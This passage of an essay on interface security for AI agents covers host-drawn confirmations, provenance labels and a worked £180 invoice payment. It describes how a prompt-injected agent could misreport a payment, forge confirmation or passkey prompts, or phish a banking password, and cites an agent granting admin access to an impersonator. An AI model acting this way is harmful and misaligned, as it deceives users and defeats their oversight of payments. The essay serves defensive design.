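The agent's explanation is harder to handle because it may be the user's only way to learn why a payment to an unfamiliar company has come up, but a compromised agent can use it to talk the user into agreeing. Kodathala and colleagues put the explanation in a marked box, but the mark didn't help the simulated approver who believed the agent. A host could therefore hide the explanation until the user has seen the payee and amount, or show it only on request. Nobody seems to have tested either arrangement on people.

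### Mark what came from somewhere else

When a web page shows a short message in an alert box, the browser puts the site's address and the word "says" above it, according to *UI security thinking outside the viewport* (2021), a post about Microsoft's Edge browser. That label stands out because the browser's own windows rarely contain text from anyone else. In a chat window, nearly all the text comes from the agent, so people would soon stop noticing an accurate label like "The assistant says" above every reply. When Li and colleagues put a reminder beside every reply, four in five participants still noticed nothing unusual.

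Hosts should instead mark where each important fact came from. Chromium's guidelines for AI models ask for three things:

- obvious signs that a feature uses a model's output;
- information about the source of the model's inputs;
- a chance to review generated text before it goes to someone else.

For a payment, the most useful note shows where the account number came from. With a note such as "Account number found in invoice.pdf", the user knows what to check. The host can produce this note without trusting the model, by searching for the exact number in the documents the agent has read. This method wouldn't work for text that the model has reworded.

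Frames from outside services also need a visible edge. *SEP-1865*, the draft specification for MCP Apps (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), lets a service state its border preference twice, first in the list that the host reviews on connecting and again when the service delivers the page. The later statement takes precedence, so a service could ask for a border during the review and for none afterwards. This is another reason for hosts to draw the edge whatever the service requests.

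### Never let content cover system controls

The Chromium project considers covering part of a genuine prompt more dangerous than faking a whole one. If a site fakes a permission prompt, clicking Allow grants nothing. If it covers the site name on a real prompt with a different name, the user grants a real permission to the wrong site. Approval requests would have the same problem. If the host correctly drew £1800 but something covered the last zero, the user would approve what looked like £180.

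The rule that an app must not hide the system's messages carries over unchanged, but hosts have to apply it in new places. In MCP Apps, the host sets the size of each frame, and a frame can't draw outside its own area. Floating and full-screen frames can take up space the host needs, so the host should close them before it asks for approval. In a chat column, new text pushes older text up, so an agent that keeps writing can move a genuine warning out of sight without covering it. The host can prevent this by keeping the request outside the scrolling area and holding back the agent's output until the user answers.

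### Fake prompts and fake password forms

Chromium's point that a fake permission prompt grants nothing depends on the browser acting only on its own prompt. If a host treats a click on a generated card as permission, or accepts the agent's claim that the user agreed, a fake prompt can grant permission.

A fake password form does harm even when the system ignores it. Password manager extensions mostly display their windows on top of the web page, where any site can draw an imitation. *Phishing Attacks against Password Manager Browser Extensions* (Anliker, Lain and Capkun, 2025) reports a phishing simulation at ETH Zurich with 29,800 participants, which detected just over 400 installations of the password managers under study. More than 30% of those users typed their master password, which unlocks all the others, into an imitation. For one manager the figure was 58%. These percentages are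 based on only about 400 users, but a phishing simulation is closer to real life than a laboratory task.

A forged form cannot collect a passkey. Willison (2024) quotes an argument that this is the whole purpose of passkeys, since a login fully resists phishing only if the user cannot hand it over. But a forger can remove the passkey option so that users fall back on their passwords. Researchers at the security firm eSentire demonstrated this with familiar login pages, according to IT Brew's *Industry pro shows one way to circumvent passkeys* (2024). A passkey for payments therefore protects the user only if the bank won't accept a password instead.

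### When the untrusted author is the user's own assistant

Browsers and operating systems offer no close precedent for an untrusted author whom the user has asked for help. Li and colleagues describe how people ask whether an unexpected email is safe, but once they have given an agent a job, they ask whether it is done. Some of their participants checked the agent's first few results, found them correct and trusted the rest. Participants who felt confident about spotting problems with AI noticed no more attacks than the others (8.0% against 8.9%).

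A host can tell people which part of the screen the assistant can't change, and that what happens there is binding. It makes little sense for the host to tell them to distrust an assistant they chose.

Plain chat and voice may have no such part. On a messaging service, the question and the answer are messages in the same conversation, and anyone who can write there can answer. Kodathala and colleagues cite a two-week study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner. In another case, someone changed their display name to the owner's, and the agent gave them administrative access.

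Speech is probably harder to protect, because a model that produces sound can imitate any chime or second voice reserved for the system. A physical button and light that the agent can't control would give the system a separate way to communicate with the user. A prompt on the user's phone is easier to arrange, but text/plain points out that phones have almost no trustworthy pixels either. It adds that reserved gestures such as Ctrl+Alt+Delete tend to confuse users and designers often remove them later.

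### An assistant pays an invoice

Suppose again that a user asks an assistant to pay a plumber's invoice for £180. The host is a desktop chat application connected to the user's bank, and the bank requires a passkey for payments. The user sees three things in turn.

| What appears | Who draws it | What it may contain | If the step before it was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary in the chat | The agent | The plumber's name, the work, the amount and a "Continue" button that grants nothing | It repeats whatever the invoice says |
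| Confirmation | The host, from the pending payment, in an area the agent can't reach | The account, the amount, where each came from, whether the user has paid this account before, and the agent's explanation in a marked box | It shows the real payment, which differs from the summary |
| Passkey prompt | The operating system | The bank's name, perhaps the user's login, and a request for a fingerprint, face scan or PIN | It looks the same, and the fingerprint authorises the payment that the host submitted |

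If a criminal has changed the account number on the invoice, the summary, the confirmation and the payment will all have the same wrong number. The host can only show that the account is new, and the user still has to phone the plumber to check it.

Suppose instead that planted text has compromised the agent. Its summary shows £180 to the plumber, but it submits a payment of £1,800 to someone else. The host's confirmation shows £1,800, so a user who reads it can stop the payment. The host can also compare the summary with the payment and point out the difference. *ReUseIt* (2025), a paper on agents that automate web tasks, recommends this kind of check for cases where an agent's account of its actions doesn't match the screen.

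The agent might also draw its own copy of the host's confirmation, showing £180. Clicking the copy moves no money as long as only the genuine confirmation can open a passkey prompt. If a payment call could open the prompt directly, the user would see a false card followed by a real system prompt, which would make the card more believable. This is the most dangerous combination in the example, and the host can prevent it by always showing its own confirmation immediately before the passkey prompt.

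If malware has altered the host, the confirmation can show £180 while the host sends the bank a request for £1,800. The passkey prompt doesn't show the payment, so the bank could receive a genuine signature for the wrong one. To catch this, the user needs to see the payee and amount on a screen the host doesn't control. Chrome's payment dialog provides such a screen when a website is dishonest, and the bank's phone app provides one when the computer is compromised.

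Lastly, the agent could fake the passkey prompt. A picture of a fingerprint sensor wouldn't let it collect a fingerprint, since touching the real sensor has no effect unless the operating system has requested a scan. But the agent could add the message "Sensor unavailable, enter your banking password" and collect what the user types. The bank can make that password useless for payments, which is safer than relying on users not to enter it.

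After the payment, the host should also draw the receipt, using the bank's response.

### Are visual boundaries worth building?

The argument against boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of an interface is that people don't use them. Bank customers typed their passwords after the padlock disappeared, and Chromium's own research found that people didn't understand the line of death, which separates the browser's interface from the web page. Emily Stark made a similar case about web addresses in *The URLephant in the Room*. Boundaries are also hard to maintain. In April 2026, after many years of work on this one line, Google fixed another flaw in Chrome that let a web page imitate the browser's interface, rated Medium in GCVE's database. A small team building a chat application would probably do worse.

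Many security engineers prefer to limit what an agent can do so that safety doesn't depend on what the user notices. Google's policy for Chrome reflects this. According to Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome*, Google treats a harmful action by the browser's AI as a security bug, but not a strange or wrong answer.

Parker describes limits of this kind in Chrome's agent. The agent is designed to share what it reads only with sites that a separate check has found relevant to the task. Frames from unrelated sites never reach the model. The browser also accepts a web address written by the model only if it is a known public one, because an invented address could carry private data to an attacker. These limits work even if the user never looks at the screen.

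*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) extends the idea to all actions. Each action must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, and its data must come from permitted sources. A strict version of the second condition would let an invoice supply an amount but not a new bank account. That would stop the altered invoice, but it would also block the first payment to any honest plumber until the user confirmed the account some other way.

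Current products are a long way from this. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own limits on agents. Twelve enforced the limits by fixed rules or by asking the user, without relying on an AI model's judgement. But no system fully combined this kind of enforcement with low user effort and formally defined rules, and none proved that its enforcement was correct. Of five commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026, four relied on frequent permission prompts at least some of the time. They found no way to set permissions for the fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, when it operated a remote browser.

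Limits on single actions can also miss harm that builds up over several. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* addresses cases in which each step is allowed but the steps together do something the user ruled out. Its Cumulative Consent Ledger tracks where data came from and shows the user what the pending action would complete. Unsafe effects fell sharply when the researchers also used the ledger to block actions.

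Even well-designed limits leave some decisions to a person. An agent that can pay a new plumber for the user can also pay a thief. A bank could cap the amount or delay first payments, but someone still needs accurate information to decide whether the account is the plumber's. The critics are right that borders and badges rarely make people notice a forgery, but a protected area for the host's confirmation is still worth building because it ensures that users who do look see the real payment. The host should then limit what the agent can do without that confirmation, to minimize the loss if something elsewhere on the screen fools the user.
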